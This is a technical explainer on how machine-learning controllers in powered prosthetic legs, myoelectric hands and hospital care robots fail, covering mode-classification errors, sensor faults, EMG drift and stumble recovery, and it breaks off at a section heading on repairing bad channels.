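# Safety assurance for robotic prostheses and mobile care robots that use machine learning

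## What are these machines, and where does machine learning enter them?

A powered prosthesis is an artificial limb with a motor. A mobile care robot is a wheeled base with one or two arms that works among patients in a hospital or a home; engineers call any robot built this way a mobile manipulator. Both machines push on people, or on things close to people. Both take their commands from software, and some of that software now consists of learned components, whose behaviour the developers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. Switching either machine off isn't always safe. A prosthetic knee that goes limp halfway down a staircase can drop its wearer, and a robot that loses power while holding a patient is as dangerous.

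### Artificial limbs

*Intuitive and versatile bionic legs* (Voß, Koelewijn and Beckerle, 2024) sorts artificial legs by how they handle energy. A passive leg stores some of the energy of each step and returns it. A semi-active leg can change how it does this. The usual example is the microprocessor knee, in which a small computer adjusts the joint's resistance. Such a knee can brake while its wearer walks down a slope, but it can't lift them up a stair. An active leg has motors that add energy.

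The Power Knee, from the Icelandic company Össur, is an active prosthetic knee that clinics can already fit. In *The clinical effects of the Össur Power Knee*, Best, Seelhoff and colleagues (2025) describe a 2.7-kilogram unit with an electric motor, a gear, a springy linkage and a removable battery. They paired it with a passive carbon-fibre foot, as the maker recommends. Research legs often motorise the ankle as well. The leg in *Effects of a Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis on Intact Joint Biomechanics*, a 2026 case series, weighs 5.66 kilograms without its batteries, which the wearer carries in a harness on the back. Its knee and ankle can each deliver a peak torque of 180 newton metres, about what a 46-kilogram weight exerts at the end of a 40-centimetre lever.

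Wearers control most motorised hands and arms through electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of muscles, usually through electrodes on the skin. A July 2026 review, *Upper limb prostheses*, dates the first use of EMG to control a hand to 1948 and the first commercial production to 1957, in Moscow. The basic scheme has changed little. Two electrodes sit in the socket, over the muscles that used to bend and straighten the wrist. Tensing one muscle group closes the hand, tensing the other opens it, and a single motor moves all the fingers together. A stronger signal can give a faster and firmer grip. To change grips, the wearer has to tense both groups at once or send some other switching signal, which is slow and takes concentration.

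### Care robots

Care robots differ most in what their designers let them touch. Moxi, made by Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas, has one arm with a two-finger gripper and handles supplies, specimens and bags of soiled laundry, according to the survey of care robots in *HoLLiE C* (Steffen, Schulze and colleagues, 2023). ROBEAR, a Japanese robot with a bear-like head, can carry a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. GARMI has two arms and brings an ultrasound device, a blood pressure monitor and an ECG to the patient, so that a doctor can conduct a visit remotely. Other research robots feed people who can't eat unaided.

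Some designs combine these jobs. *D.O.T. PAQUITOP, an Autonomous Mobile Manipulator for Hospital Assistance* (Tagliavini, Baglieri and colleagues, 2023) presents a robot from the Politecnico di Torino meant for a blood transfusion ward. Two people must normally confirm that a bag of blood matches its patient. The designers proposed that the robot make the second check by reading electronic tags, and that it also measure vital signs and carry the bags.

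ALTER-EGO, from the Italian Institute of Technology and the University of Pisa, is a two-wheeled robot about 1.2 metres tall, with two arms whose stiffness it can vary. According to the University of Pisa, a clinician can control it from a distance (teleoperation) with a headset and a joystick, seeing through its cameras and using its hands and voice. It can also do simple jobs on its own, such as guiding a patient down a corridor or asking for a pain score.

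### Three layers of control

Engineers usually split the control of a powered leg into three layers. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* (Tucker, Olivier and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard account. The top layer infers what the wearer wants to do. This is called intent recognition, and for a leg it mainly means identifying the locomotion mode, such as level walking, climbing stairs or descending a ramp. The middle layer turns that intention into a force or motion for each joint. The bottom layer compares this command with the joint's actual force or motion and drives the motor to reduce the difference.

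The middle layer is the least obvious of these. Many legs use impedance control, which makes the joint behave like a spring with a shock absorber:

torque = stiffness × (rest angle − actual angle) − damping × speed of rotation

A finite state machine, a written list of phases with a rule for moving from each to the next, changes the stiffness, rest angle and damping as the foot lands, rolls forward and lifts off. Stairs need different values from level ground. Trained clinicians can take up to five hours to find good values for a single patient, according to *End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis* (Shim, Nuesslein and colleagues, 2026). This time is one of the main reasons researchers want to learn the behaviour from data.

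A care robot can be divided into the same three layers. The top layer takes in a nurse's request, a remote operator's hand movement or an item on a delivery schedule. The middle layer plans a path through the ward or a motion of the arm, and the bottom layer runs the wheels and joints. Not all builders divide the layers this way. HoLLiE, the two-armed hospital robot that Steffen and colleagues built in Karlsruhe, spreads its software over three computers, and path planning runs on the top one.

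HoLLiE also provides an example of a hand-written middle layer. A nurse can steer the heavy robot by pushing or pulling on its arm. The software ignores any force of 20 newtons or less (roughly the weight of two kilograms), so that vibration doesn't set the robot rolling. Above that, the speed rises in proportion to the force, up to a maximum of half a metre per second at 120 newtons. The software then blends each new speed with the old one, 2 per cent new to 98 per cent old, a hundred times a second, so the robot takes about half a second to get most of the way to the speed its user is asking for. Anyone can read these rules and work out the worst motion they can command, which is much harder with a learned component.

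All of this depends on sensors:

- EMG electrodes pick up the electrical activity of a muscle, which starts some tens of milliseconds before the muscle pulls.
- Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rate of rotation, from which software estimates how a thigh or a foot is tilted.
- Load cells measure the forces passing through the limb, and the better ones also measure the moments that bend and twist it.
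- Encoders measure the angle of a joint or a motor.
- Depth cameras measure the distance to whatever appears at each point of their picture, and laser scanners measure distances in a sweep around the robot.
- Force/torque sensors on a robot arm measure how hard the arm and its surroundings push and twist against each other. HoLLiE's sit in its shoulders.

### Which layers are learned

The most powerful prostheses on the market seem to use the least machine learning. Össur (2022) advertised the Power Knee as a device that "learns and adjusts" to its wearer's speed. But Best and colleagues describe its default software as a finite state machine that changes mode on cues the wearer can understand and that clinicians adjust through a mobile app. Such a controller can adapt to walking speed without any component fitted to data. Voß and colleagues also found no prosthetic leg on sale in 2024 that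 used muscle signals (EMG).

In laboratories, researchers have applied machine learning to the top and middle levels of control in prosthetic legs. At the top level, they train classifiers to choose the locomotion mode from the leg's sensor signals, so that the wearer doesn't have to press a key fob or make a special movement. *A Deep Learning Framework With Domain Generalization and Few-Shot Learning*, from September 2025, reports that these classifiers are highly accurate in the laboratory when the training data come from the person who will wear the leg. This requirement is demanding because someone has to record and label data for every new patient.

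For the middle layer, Best and colleagues replaced the Power Knee's own software with a controller they derived from recordings of able-bodied people. The controller continuously follows the angle of the wearer's thigh instead of switching from phase to phase. In a 2026 study with a similar method, *Controlling Powered Prosthesis Joint Impedance Over Continuous Stance Transitions*, two amputees moved between level walking and stairs with no individual tuning.

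Shim and colleagues went furthest, merging the two upper layers into a controller that does not identify a locomotion mode. They trained neural networks on about 29,000 steps by 18 people with above-knee amputations. Every 10 milliseconds, the controller takes in the last 1.87 seconds of readings from encoders, inertial sensors and a load cell. It outputs a torque for the knee and the ankle while the foot is on the ground, and a path for both joints over the next 300 milliseconds while the leg swings.

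This design still includes a good deal of hand-written software. A threshold on the load cell determines whether the foot counts as being on the ground. Two damping rules slow a knee that starts to buckle or nears the end of its range, and a conventional current controller drives the motors. For people whose steps were not in the training set, the networks' torque estimates accounted for only 37 to 59 per cent of the variation, depending on the joint and the terrain. Some of the error probably comes from the training data, which the team had pooled from experiments with differing control settings. Three able-bodied people wearing the leg on an adapter, and one amputee, walked on it over level ground, ramps and stairs. This shows that the idea works, but four people are far too few to estimate how often it fails.

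The learned top layer is already sold for prosthetic hands. Coapt's Complete Control system fits itself to the wearer's muscle patterns and then drives standard artificial arms and hands. Its entry in the US device database, AccessGUDID's *COMPLETE CONTROL System Gen2 (B618N1)*, lists it as in commercial distribution. *User Performance With a Transradial Multi-Articulating Hand Prosthesis* (2023) covers people who used pattern recognition at home. On calibration recordings, pattern recognition picked the right grip from three to five choices 81.5 per cent of the time. The signals were good enough for control that matched or beat the two-electrode method, which suggests that method is limited.

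Some care robots already on the market also use machine learning. The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026) describes a "world model", a model of hospital surroundings that the company trains on data from its fleet and uses to navigate, carry out tasks and recover when something goes wrong. The company continues to train the model on new data from the wards, so the robot's behaviour can change after delivery. Research groups are also testing vision-language-action models, large learned models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements.

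### What is in use in late 2026

Clinics can fit a powered knee today, but few do, because the evidence of benefit is thin. Össur launched the current Power Knee in February 2022. A motorised rival, the Intuy Knee from the Dutch firm Reboocon Bionics, is also in use. Park (2026), in *WillowWood invests in the maker of the Intuy powered knee*, reported in November that Reboocon's American partner had invested in the firm. Best and colleagues describe a 14-month trial of the previous Power Knee in which 12 participants generally had poorer mobility than on a microprocessor knee, and many dropped out. Their own test of the lighter current model, with seven amputees, had some better results. The three participants with lower mobility stood up from a chair 29 per cent faster than on their usual prostheses with Össur's software, and 37 per cent faster with a data-driven controller. Neither controller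 significantly improved endurance.

The microprocessor knee therefore remains the advanced prosthetic leg technology that a patient is likely to get. *Who Controls the Prosthetic Leg?* (Toda, 2026) reports that it improves safety and confidence but doesn't consistently make users more active. The simple two-electrode hand is still the most commonly prescribed type worldwide for people who have lost a hand below the elbow. Laboratories continue to develop adaptive hands. *FAU Engineers Prosthetic Hand That Learns, Adapts to Each User* (Galoustian, 2026) describes one from Florida Atlantic University in which a trained model turns forearm muscle activity into hand commands in real time.

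Moxi is the clearest example of a care robot in daily use. Diligent has placed it in more than 25 US hospitals and began rolling out Moxi 2.0 in August 2026. Open Magazine's *Renting Robots Is the Future* reports a fleet of about 100 robots, which hospitals rent. Children's Hospital Los Angeles alone reports more than 40,000 deliveries. CBS News reported that three of the robots move linens, medication and patients' belongings at Cedars-Sinai, also in Los Angeles.

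The Star's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes a trial of the ALTER-EGO robot that began in April at the Maugeri hospital in Milan, on a ward for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually takes away control of the muscles. In June an operator was still controlling the robot remotely, with autonomous work planned from July. It can fetch water or stand in for an absent doctor, but a neurologist there said that nobody had considered letting it give out pills. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that most clinical robots are similarly limited, in that they still work in narrow settings, follow fixed behaviours or need close control by a clinician.

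Learned software has reached the market mainly in devices that exert small forces, such as prosthetic hands, and in robots that handle supplies rather than patients. Learned controllers for strong motors that act on a patient's body are still largely confined to laboratories and trials. Manufacturers don't publish their control software in full, so there may be exceptions.

### Why a wrong output matters more here

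Software that reads X-rays also makes mistakes, but they have no effect until somebody acts on them. A radiologist can look at the image again or order another test. Wu and colleagues distinguish reasoning about care from acting on the patient, and warn that an error in the reasoning can directly affect a robot's movements unless human oversight or a safety control stops it.

The wearer of a powered leg has no time to check its commands before the motors act on them. The controller that Shim and colleagues tested issues a command every 10 milliseconds, while a person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a surprise, so about 20 commands reach the motors before the wearer can respond to the first. Because each command is replaced so quickly, a bad one that lasts a single cycle may end before the limb has moved much. The dangerous errors are those that persist, such as a wrong locomotion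 mode that lasts an entire stride.

Care robots are often slower. Someone standing next to HoLLiE has a fair chance of stepping aside or pressing one of its four emergency stops, which cut power to all its moving parts. But the people these robots serve are often the least able to do either. A patient with advanced ALS, for example, may be unable to push the robot's arm away or reach a button.

Nobody can review each output of such a machine before it takes effect, so its makers have to establish in advance that it will behave acceptably or build in a safeguard for when it doesn't. That leaves three questions: how these machines fail, especially when sensor data is poor or the operator is far away; what would show that one is safe enough to use; and who approves it, given that the legal device classes fit it badly in places.

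## What happens when a powered leg misreads its wearer?

When a powered leg selects the wrong locomotion mode, it can harm its wearer through the torques it then applies. This is easiest to see by tracing one decision from the sensors to the motor.

### From sensor readings to torque

The software keeps the most recent stretch of sensor readings, called a window. It boils the window down to a few summary numbers, or features, such as the average load on the leg and how far the thigh has rotated. Around the moment when the foot lands or lifts off, a classifier compares these features with labelled steps in its training data and outputs the likeliest mode. The middle layer looks up the settings stored for that mode and puts them into the spring-and-damper rule of impedance control. In symbols, this impedance law is:

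torque = −k(θ − θ0) − b · (angular velocity)

Here θ is the angle of the joint, θ0 its rest angle, k its stiffness and b its damping. The controller needs values of θ0, k and b for each joint in each phase of the stride, so a leg with a motorised knee and ankle and four phases per stride needs at least 24 settings for every mode, according to *A Mode-Unified, Continuous, and Biomimetic Control Strategy of a Robotic Lower Limb* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). If the controller selects the wrong mode, it replaces all of these settings at once.

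Suppose the knee is bent 20 degrees just after the foot lands, and k is 3 newton metres per degree (a made-up but reasonable figure). Ignoring damping, the torque on level ground, where the rest angle is 5 degrees, is −3 × (20 − 5) = −45 newton metres. The minus sign means the motor is pushing the knee straight, which holds the wearer up.

On the way down a steep staircase, the knee has to bend under load to lower the body to the next step. For a 35-degree staircase, Kim and colleagues set the spring's equilibrium angle, θ0, to 99 per cent of the knee's current angle while the leg bears weight. With the knee at 20 degrees, θ0 is 19.8 degrees and the spring torque is only −0.6 newton metres, so damping provides nearly all the resistance that slows the descent. If the leg uses these settings on flat ground, it gives way when the wearer leans on it. The knee is too stiff to lower the wearer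 if the leg uses its flat-ground settings at the top of the stairs.

### How often this happens

People with a leg amputation take 3,000 to 4,000 steps a day. As Shim and colleagues point out, a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time would get 30 to 40 of those steps wrong, or more than 10,000 a year. Many classifiers do worse. *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, a review of legs that use muscle signals, lists reported accuracies of 75 to 99 per cent. To make only one error a day, a classifier would need to be right about 99.97 per cent of the time, and demonstrating that accuracy would take far more steps than any of these studies recorded.

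This sum assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, but errors cluster where the terrain changes. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* reports that error rates are much higher at transitions than in steady walking, and that errors at transitions are the most likely to cause injury. The top of a staircase is an obvious example. In *Ambulation Mode Classification of Individuals with Transfemoral Amputation through A-Mode Sonomyography*, which used ultrasound readings of the thigh muscles, 40 per cent of errors began or ended within a tenth of a second of a change of mode. In nearly all of those, the classifier identified the right change but at the wrong time. Across all transitions, its timing ranged from 0.66 seconds early to 1.26 seconds late.

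The sum also treats all errors as equally bad, and experiments show that they aren't.

### Errors made on purpose

Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and Helen Huang built a powered knee that they could program to make mistakes. In a 2012 pilot, an able-bodied man who had practised for 30 hours wore the knee on an adapter and walked on a treadmill in a safety harness. Every few strides, the software switched from the settings for walking to those for standing, climbing a ramp or descending one. The researchers varied when in the stride the error began and whether it lasted 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. After each error, they asked the man whether he felt stable.

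He felt stable after every error of 100 milliseconds. The results for errors of 300 milliseconds were mixed:

| When the error began | Walking taken for standing | Walking taken for ramp ascent | Walking taken for ramp descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot has landed, knee bending under load | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |
| Leg carrying weight, knee straightening | Stable | Unstable | Stable |
| Foot about to lift off | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
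| Leg swinging, knee bending | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| Leg swinging, knee straightening | Stable | Stable | Stable |

The team also calculated how much each error changed the mechanical work done at the knee. Work is the torque multiplied by the angular velocity, summed over time. It is positive when the motor adds energy to the stride and negative when the joint absorbs it. Errors that made the man feel unstable generally changed the work more, but the threshold depended on the phase of the stride. A change of 0.3 joules was enough to make him feel unstable just after landing, but he didn't notice changes of about 2 joules just before lift-off.

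The main experiment tested five able-bodied people and two above-knee amputees, and it included a fourth type of error. Participants often failed to notice errors that were brief or occurred while the leg was off the ground, but they noticed errors that lasted longer or occurred while the leg was carrying weight. The most noticeable errors involved a large change in mechanical work. NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* reports the same pattern.

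Zhang, Liu and Huang proposed judging classifiers by their "critical errors", the ones that disturb the wearer's balance, instead of by accuracy. The two measures can rank classifiers differently. For example, one classifier might make 40 mistakes a day, all late in the leg's swing, while another makes five, all just after the foot lands. The second is more accurate, but the first is safer to wear because its mistakes are less likely to disturb the wearer's balance.

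Critical errors are a better measure but a more subjective one, because the pilot defined them by whether one man felt unstable, and a person can feel unstable without being close to falling. Which errors are critical also depends on the leg's settings, so a list made for one controller may be wrong for another. In the pilot, mistaking level walking for ramp ascent felt unstable in both phases when the leg was firmly carrying weight, although Tucker and colleagues suggest that confusing two such similar modes often does little harm. Whether this error is harmful matters because the review of muscle-controlled legs found that classifiers confuse ramps and level ground more than any other pair.

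### Waiting, or letting the wearer choose

If a brief error is harmless, a leg can wait a little before it changes mode. Simon and colleagues in Chicago found that delaying the decision by 90 milliseconds cut the overall error rate from 1.30 to 0.42 per cent. If those rates held for every step of the day, the delay would cut the wearer's daily errors from between 39 and 52 to between 13 and 17.

The drawback is that at each real change of terrain, the joint runs on the old settings for another 90 milliseconds. The designers accept this short error at every transition in return for fewer long ones. The man in the pilot never felt errors of 100 milliseconds, which suggests the trade is a good one, but he was walking on a treadmill in a single mode. An error in the first tenth of a second on a descending stair may be harder to tolerate.

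In *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses*, Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015) had five able-bodied people and two amputees move between types of terrain while an experimenter switched the control mode by hand, sometimes early and sometimes late. The team found a range of safe moments for switching, according to the review of muscle-controlled legs. A classifier therefore doesn't have to switch at one exact instant, but some delays in the ultrasound study lasted more than a second, about a whole stride.

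A designer can also let the wearer choose the mode. Tucker and colleagues think this is why many commercial legs rely on manual switching, which is clumsy but unambiguous. Lang, Laubscher and colleagues (2025) made it less clumsy with a smartwatch app. The wearer swipes to change mode, and the watch vibrates in response. The app avoids classifier errors, but the wearer can still make mistakes, such as forgetting to swipe. Those are at least easier to make sense of than a classifier's errors, which Voß and colleagues argue are hard for wearers to understand and compensate for.

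### When the muscle signal goes bad

All the errors described so far can happen even when every sensor works. Degraded sensing causes more, usually in the EMG signals. A leg socket is a bad place for electrodes because the skin sweats and slides against the socket wall. The signals drift over hours and change abruptly when an electrode shifts or loses contact.

*Detection of and Compensation for EMG Disturbances for Powered Lower Limb Prosthesis* (2015) tested a way to detect such changes. A statistical model of clean training data gives each new set of EMG features a log likelihood, a measure of how probable those features would be if the signal were clean. Disturbed signals scored much lower than undisturbed ones, both in simulations and in recordings with shifted electrodes. Once the software flags a disturbance, it can ignore the EMG and choose the mode from the mechanical sensors alone.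 Because the check detects unusual signals, it might also flag valid EMG when a wearer does something missing from the training data, such as stepping sideways into a car.

*A real-time, practical sensor fault-tolerant module for robust EMG pattern recognition* (Zhang and Huang, 2015) describes a module with several fault detectors. The module removes only the disturbed signals from the classifier's input and relies on the overlap between neighbouring muscles to make up for the loss.

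If the EMG signal fails, falling back on the mechanical sensors makes the leg less accurate. In a trial with seven leg amputees, Hargrove, Young and colleagues (2015) reduced the classification error by 6.2 percentage points by adding EMG and gait-timing information to the mechanical sensors. Over a day of 3,000 to 4,000 steps, that would be roughly 190 to 250 fewer errors. Losing EMG alone would add at most that many errors, because the leg would still have the timing information. Powered legs on the market avoid EMG faults by relying on mechanical sensors, according to *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration*.

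Slow drift in the EMG signal needs a different remedy, since no single reading looks wrong. In *An Adaptive Pattern Recognition Algorithm for a Powered Lower Limb Prosthesis*, Spanias (2016) developed a classifier that updates itself with new data as the EMG changes. *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition* describes a test of a similar idea on people walking with a powered leg. The adaptive and fixed classifiers performed about equally in the first session. As the EMG changed over later sessions, the adaptive one quickly recovered its accuracy.

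Nobody labels a wearer's steps outside the laboratory, so software that adapts to the wearer has to supply the labels itself. If it misclassifies ramps as level ground often enough, it may learn the mistake. Adaptation also means that, after some months, the controller on the wearer's leg differs slightly from the one the clinic tested.

### Removing the classifier

Two designs published in 2026 do not use mode labels. One is a neural-network controller that Shim and colleagues tested on three able-bodied people and one amputee. When the amputee lifted a thigh to climb a stair, the leg's movement changed smoothly to suit. On ramps, the knee was more bent at landing the steeper the slope, as in the training data. But it bent less than it should have on every slope, and the shortfall was largest on the gentlest ones. The team attributes this to the training data being mostly level walking,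 which produces sensor readings similar to those on a gentle ramp, so the network's output falls somewhere between the two. This design can still misread its wearer, but its errors are a matter of degree and can't be reported as a count of wrong labels.

The networks were also less accurate in live tests than on recorded data. The team first fed them sensor recordings from a walk under a conventional controller, and the predicted ankle angle typically differed from that controller's by about 1 degree. When the networks ran the leg themselves, the error was more than 3 degrees. Each small deviation changed the leg's movement, which changed the next sensor readings, which led to a further deviation. A controller of this kind needs good accuracy on recorded data, but that accuracy doesn't show that the leg will behave well once the network is driving it.

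### Two hand-written brakes

While the foot is on the ground, Shim and colleagues add their two damping rules, one against buckling and one against hitting the end of the knee's range, to the networks' output:

commanded torque = network torque + damping torque + end-stop torque

damping torque = min(cap, max(0, 5 × angular velocity))

end-stop torque = B × angular velocity if the knee is nearly straight and still straightening, otherwise 0

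In these formulas, unlike in the impedance law above, a positive torque straightens the knee. Angular velocity is positive while the knee bends and is in radians per second, and B is an adjustable gain. (The order of "min" and "max" follows the team's description of the rule. Their printed formula reverses it, which would apply the full cap all the time.)

The damping term is weak. Its cap is 10 per cent of body weight, which would be about 8 newton metres for an 80-kilogram person in the units the team uses for torque elsewhere. If that person's full weight acts 5 centimetres behind the knee, it bends the joint with a torque of about 40 newton metres. The damping can slow a collapse but can't prevent one, so the wearer still depends on the network to produce enough torque. The team also adjusted both terms for each user's comfort, and reports that people could walk without them. Such adjustments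 are reasonable in a laboratory, but a protection is hard to rely on if the wearer can have it turned down for comfort.

### Is the load cell a single point of failure?

The team also used integrated gradients to find which of the 28 sensor channels mattered most. This method moves the inputs step by step from a baseline (here, quiet standing) to their actual values and adds up how much each one contributes to the change in output. The load cell's measurement of the moment that bends the leg forwards and backwards accounted for about 72 per cent of the rise in peak ankle torque during level walking. When the researchers set this signal to zero in recorded data, the predicted peak torque fell by 76 per cent.

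The signal is a sensible cue, since people load the leg harder when they walk faster. But depending on it that heavily causes problems even when the sensor works. One of the able-bodied testers had never worn the device and loaded it unusually. Ankle torque rose with walking speed for the other three, as it should, but fell for this person.

The bending signal is probably not a single point of failure, which is a part whose breakdown alone can bring down the whole system. Losing the signal would weaken the ankle's push-off, which is tiring and might cause a stumble, but the knee would still hold. Failure of the whole load cell is more worrying, because it also measures the force along the leg, which the controller uses to detect whether the foot is on the ground. If that reading stuck near zero, the software would start to swing the leg while the wearer was standing on it.

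*Whole Body Awareness for Controlling a Robotic Transfemoral Prosthesis* describes another experiment in which something similar happened. The software sometimes mistakenly detected the start of a swing while the artificial leg was carrying all the wearer's weight, and unlocked the knee. This happened with only one participant and never lasted more than a stride.

Shim and colleagues argue that a false reading of contact is less serious than a wrong mode, because it corrects itself the next time the load crosses the threshold. That is true of a noise spike, but if a wire breaks or the sensor drifts, the measured load may never cross the threshold. Legs with hand-written controllers commonly depend on a load cell in the same way, so machine learning didn't create this weakness. It did make part of the weakness harder to see, because the team had to probe the network to find out how much it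 relied on the bending signal. They haven't reported a test in which the sensor failed while someone was wearing the leg. Until someone runs one, it's safest to treat the load cell as a single point of failure.

### One controller for every slope

Kim and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Shim's controller, published the other design in October 2026. They kept the impedance law but made k, b and θ0 vary smoothly with the slope of the ground, from 35 degrees downhill to 35 degrees uphill, and treated stairs as a steep slope. They fitted the settings to recordings of able-bodied people and limited the stiffness and damping to a safe range.

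A smooth function limits the harm from a misreading. If the leg mistakes a 9-degree ramp for a 7-degree one, its settings are slightly wrong, whereas a classifier that confuses a ramp with a staircase replaces all of them. The function also covers slopes between those in the data. Nine people walked on a 13-degree ramp and six climbed stairs equivalent to a 15-degree slope, though the recordings included neither.

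The evidence for this controller is broader than for Shim's, as all ten people who tested it were above-knee amputees. But the researchers supplied the slope instead of having the leg estimate it, so the experiment shows only that the settings suit the terrain when the slope is known. It provides no equivalent of a classifier's error rate, which measures how often the leg would misread the ground. Kim and colleagues name slope estimation as the next step.

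The ankle was also weaker than intended, reaching only 75 per cent of its target peak torque going up and 56 per cent going down. The controller switches to its late-stance settings when the other foot passes the artificial one, which often happened before the ankle had bent far enough to load its virtual spring. Detecting that moment also requires motion sensors on the sound leg, which adds equipment that the wearer must put on every morning and that can fail. Copying able-bodied movement left the knee so bent at landing on descents that wearers were unsteady, and the team had to correct the angles by up to 10 degrees.

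### Soft ground and stumbles

Some conditions, such as soft ground, fit neither a mode nor a slope. *Control of Powered Ankle-Foot Prostheses on Compliant Terrain* (Karakasis, Scully and colleagues, 2025) compares two controllers on a powered ankle. The standard one doesn't adapt the joint's path when the surface gives way, while the alternative lets researchers set the ankle's stiffness directly. The alternative made walking steadier in most conditions on a treadmill that imitates foam, though the three people who tried it were not amputees.

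A stumble is harder to handle because the leg has only a fraction of a second to respond. *Development and evaluation of a powered knee stumble recovery controller*, by King, Eveld and colleagues, puts the risk of falling after a stumble at 200 times the usual level for above-knee amputees. The gap was smaller but still large in treadmill experiments by the same group at Vanderbilt University. Able-bodied people recovered every time they tripped on an obstacle, while amputees on their usual prostheses, walking more slowly, recovered 46 per cent of the time.

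People recover from a trip in two main ways. If the foot catches early in the swing, they usually lift it over the obstacle in the same step. If it catches late, they put it down at once and clear the obstacle with the next step. Lifting takes a quick, powered bend of the knee, which a passive prosthesis can't provide. A motorised knee can, but its movement has to match the wearer's choice. King and colleagues warn that a mismatch makes recovery harder.

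The Vanderbilt group's solution uses hand-written rules. Motion sensors detect the jolt of the collision. For the next 20 milliseconds, the software records how the thigh and shin move relative to their normal path. If the collision has pushed the leg at least 10 degrees to the outside of that path, which usually means the wearer's thigh is still swinging forward, the knee bends to lift the foot. Otherwise it straightens to support the wearer. The software decides before the wearer's own reflexes begin, since those take about 60 milliseconds to start.

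Three amputees tested this controller against one that always lowered the foot. They wore a harness while researchers dropped a 16-kilogram steel block in front of the foot at varying moments, and they counted backwards by sevens so that they couldn't prepare. The software detected all 69 trips and raised no false alarms. When the trip came early in the swing, one person recovered every time with both controllers. Another never recovered with the lowering-only controller but did so in 62.5 per cent of trials when the knee could also lift. The third recovered in 75 per cent of trials with the lowering-only controller and in 50 per cent when the knee could also lift.

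This third participant, who was born with a limb difference and had probably never used the lifting response on that side, kept starting to lift the foot and then putting it down. This happened in seven trips, four of which ended in a failed recovery, even though the controller's choice was correct under its own rules each time. Even so, all three participants' upper bodies tended to pitch forward less with the new controller. They had all tried the lowering-only version first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

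## What happens when a prosthetic hand loses part of its muscle signal?

A powered leg that loses its muscle signal (EMG) can still use its mechanical sensors to choose a locomotion mode. Most powered hands have no such fallback because they rely on EMG alone to determine which grip the wearer wants. If the signal degrades, the hand may open while holding a cup of hot tea, or stay shut when the wearer wants to let go of a hot pan. *The Need to Work Arm in Arm* warns that unwanted movements outside the laboratory can injure the wearer or damage the device.

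### From muscle signal to grip

A prosthetic hand with pattern recognition processes the muscle signal (EMG) in short, overlapping windows. In *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?*, Hariri, Englehart and Scheme (2026) used eight electrodes around the forearm and 200-millisecond windows that started 25 milliseconds apart. A classifier assigns each window to a class, such as hand open, hand close or no motion. The class determines the movement, and the strength of the contraction determines its speed.

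The people in that experiment moved a cursor on a screen instead of a hand, but the speed rule is a conventional one:

speed = (intensity − low threshold) / (high threshold − low threshold), limited to between 0 and 1

The intensity is the sum of the average signal sizes from all the electrodes. The thresholds come from calibration, when the software records examples of each gesture from the wearer. The low threshold is 10% of the way from the weakest intensity in those examples to the strongest, and the high threshold is 70% of the way.

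Suppose a wearer's closing contractions ranged from 10 to 50 units during calibration (made-up figures). The thresholds are 14 and 38, and an intensity of 26 closes the hand at half speed. If a loose electrode adds 12 units of noise, the intensity rises to 38 and the hand closes at full speed. If a broken wire removes 12 units, the intensity drops to 14 and the hand doesn't move. Both cases assume that the classifier still picks the right class, which a bad electrode makes less likely.

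Repeated classification errors can make the hand twitch. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReactEMG*, call this "flicker" when it happens during a held grip. Their software reduces it by averaging the predictions of several overlapping windows, which adds a short delay. They also argue that ordinary accuracy can hide flicker, so they counted a change of gesture as correct only if the output switched close to the right moment and stayed steady before and after.

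### How the signal goes bad

Sweat changes the electrical contact between the skin and the electrodes, so the signals drift, as they do in a leg socket. The wearer's muscle patterns gradually diverge from the ones the classifier learned, so a grip that worked in the morning may fail by the afternoon.

Lift-off, when an electrode loses contact with the skin, is more sudden. *QA-CMIF* (Tao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the electrode's amplifier then picks up a strong hum at the mains frequency and its baseline jumps. Software can misclassify this as a vigorous contraction and move the hand while the wearer is resting.

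A broken wire instead makes the signal go flat, which resembles a relaxed muscle, and the hand may not respond when the wearer tries to open it. Hargrove, Miller and colleagues (2018) describe a home trial in *Control within a virtual environment is correlated to functional outcomes*. Its nine users tried to recalibrate their arms 326 times in all, and only five attempts failed, mostly because of broken wires.

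Electrodes also shift when the wearer takes the prosthesis off and puts it back on. Each electrode records a slightly different mix of muscles after the shift, so the contraction that used to close the hand may produce another movement. Kyranou, Vijayakumar and Erden (2018), in *Causes of Performance Degradation in Non-invasive Electromyographic Pattern Recognition*, estimate that the largest likely shift in everyday use is about 1 centimetre. *Real-time robustness evaluation of regression based myoelectric control against arm position change* reports an average shift of 1.16 centimetres after people put the electrodes back on, and their control became substantially worse. The size of the shift poorly predicted how much control worsened, which suggests that careful placement won't solve the whole problem.

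Arm position matters because some of the muscles under the electrodes also help hold the arm up. *Current Trends and Confounding Factors in Myoelectric Control* explains that this muscle activity changes with the arm's position and that moving the arm adds more activity. A wearer who calibrated the hand with an elbow on the table may therefore get the wrong grip when reaching for a high shelf. People can compensate to some extent. In the experiment that measured electrode shift, changing the arm's position made users work their muscles harder but didn't significantly worsen their control.

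Working harder may tire the muscles, and fatigue changes the signal again by raising its amplitude and shifting its energy to lower frequencies. According to Kyranou's review, the mean or median frequency can fall by more than half during one sustained contraction. Amplitude also rises when the wearer grips harder, so it can't reveal fatigue by itself. If amplitude and frequency both rise, the muscle is producing more force, but if amplitude rises while frequency falls, it is getting tired. A controller that follows the speed rule above without checking for fatigue could move a tired wearer's hand faster than intended.

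### Repairing the bad channels

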